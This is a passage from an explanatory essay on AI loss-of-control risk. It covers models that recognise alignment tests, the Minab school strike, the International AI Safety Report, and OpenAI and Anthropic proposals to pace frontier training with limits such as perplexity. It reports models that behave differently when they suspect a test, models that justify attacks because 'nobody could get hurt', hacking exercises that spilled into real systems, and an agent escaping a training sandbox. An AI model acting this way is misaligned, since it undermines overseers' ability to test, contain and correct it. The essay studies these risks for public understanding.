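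The low rate may also be misleading, because a model that suspects a test may behave differently from one that does not. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Suppose that the same share applied to the sandbox test. The observed rate would then be a weighted average:

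3.1% = 0.96 × (rate when suspicious) + 0.04 × (rate when unsuspicious)

Because the model was so rarely unsuspicious, the test result is compatible with any rate of misbehaviour when unsuspicious from zero to about 78 per cent. The upper figure assumes that the model never misbehaved when suspicious.

This calculation somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the two figures come from different tests and a model can consider a possibility without believing it. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, but Opus 5.5 had nearly the same breach rate, so suspicion probably doesn't explain the whole improvement since Mythos 5.

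A model that suspects it is being tested may behave well because it thinks someone is marking it, or take risks because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Mythos 5 and the internal research model justified their attacks by saying nobody could get hurt. Suspicion could therefore make test results look better or worse than real behaviour, so researchers can't correct for it by raising every measured rate of misbehaviour. They need tests that a model cannot tell from ordinary work, or better ways to see what is driving its choices. Until they have them, good test results are weak reassurance about a superintelligence, which would probably be even better at recognising a test.

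### The Minab school strike

People can also lose control by relying on a machine that always follows their instructions. A disputed example comes from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. According to *Newsweek*'s *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

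The accounts of what went wrong differ:

- Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.
- Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as *Outlook India* reported in September.
- Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told interviewers in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.
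- The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

These accounts could all be true. The software may have processed an old record as its makers intended, and an officer may have approved the result because he or she lacked the time or saw no reason to check it. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Fifty teams working in parallel would have had 72 minutes for each target, which might be enough for a careful check or far too little, depending on their other work.

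Outdated intelligence can also cause such disasters without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence officers, using outdated maps, mistook it for a Yugoslav arms agency. To blame reliance on AI for Minab, an investigator would have to show that the system made people less likely to notice the error or worked too fast for them to notice it. The evidence would include what Maven recommended, how long reviewers spent on it and who received the warnings.

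Even on the officials' account, Minab was not a takeover, and commanders could still have switched the system off. If that account is right, Minab was closer to the danger Bundy described, that people would overrate machines. It would also show that a human signature guarantees little when the signer depends on the machine for the facts. A more capable system would probably make fewer such errors, but its users would have less practice at catching them.

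### How the International AI Safety Report judges the risk

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing to a common scientific assessment. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contributed to the 2026 edition, which has the backing of some thirty countries. They give no agreed probability or date for loss of control. Some experts consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and others think the chance is modest but the harm would be so severe that the risk deserves attention.

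The writers judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, though the systems were improving in relevant ways, such as working for long periods without help. For people to lose control, an AI system would have to be able to evade oversight, carry out long plans and keep people from stopping it. It would also have to be disposed to use those abilities and have the opportunity to do so. The writers had already noticed that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often.

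That edition came out in February, before the summer's disclosures. Since then, Claude models have spent between 10 and 34 hours at a time on hacking exercises that spilled into real systems, so the judgement about long autonomous work now looks somewhat too reassuring. The judgement about evading oversight has held up better, at least in Anthropic's four cases. Nothing since February justifies a single estimate of the risk, because the experts disagreed mainly about future systems and the incidents involved present ones.

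### Proposals to limit the pace

By late 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies were asking for limits on their own industry. On 30 November, Altman, who thought the singularity was close, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve, but a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one.

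Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that even if AI is perfectly aligned with human goals, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". An owner who can't follow a machine's reasons can only accept or refuse its advice, and refusing becomes harder the better its past advice has been.

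Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that careful companies do not fall behind. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a training sandbox, and that OpenAI says the competitive disadvantage is real.

As a yardstick they suggest perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, … p_N, then

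loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N, and perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight words. A lower perplexity means better prediction. Text is never wholly predictable, so the lowest possible perplexity must be above 1, but nobody knows what it is. There is also no particular value at which people can no longer supervise a model. Pachocki acknowledges both difficulties. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him as saying that publishing OpenAI's figures gives competitors a clearer view of its position, but that the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighs this.

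Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but gave three reasons why loss alone would make a poor limit.

A limit on loss, the measure of a model's error in predicting text, does not account for later training. After learning to predict text, models go through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for solving problems. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

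A company could game a limit on pre-training perplexity by altering its training so that the measured loss got worse while the model stayed as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) make the same objection in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, and note that an extremely capable model could do without the letter Z. If one word in 300 contains a Z and the model gives each of these a probability of one in ten trillion, those words alone would add about 0.1 to the loss and raise perplexity by about 10 per cent, though the model would be hardly less useful.

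Rules that limited only the first stage of training could push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce unintended goals. According to 凤凰网, he cites evidence that faulty training exercises contributed to some recent incidents. But in its September assessment, Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and such reasoning had not become more common during reinforcement learning.

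Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but harder to measure than loss. A model that suspects a test might hide its skill at evading monitors, whereas a developer can calculate loss directly from the model's predictions. That is a good reason to keep loss as one measure among several. Larsen and colleagues recommend roughly the same. They think a limit on perplexity would do some good, but less than other ways of slowing progress.

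Amodei has also proposed a speed limit. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. The wait gives researchers time to find faults before they can spread to later models, but it will slow progress by much less than 14 days per model, because researchers can keep using the previous model.

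These are promises by individual companies. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen if they did not.
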